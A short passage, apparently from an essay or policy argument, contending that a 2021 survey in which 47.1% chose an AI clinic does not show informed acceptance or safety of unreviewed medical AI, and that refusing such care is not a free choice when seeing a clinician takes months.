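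Opponents would have to show that people who know the error rates accept unreviewed AI, turn up for it and follow its advice. They would also have to show that anyone who refuses it can see a clinician within a reasonable time, since software today or a doctor in six months is hardly a free choice. Even then, a favourable result would not be evidence of safety. The 47.1% who chose an AI clinic in 2021 based their choice on a short description of an invented product.
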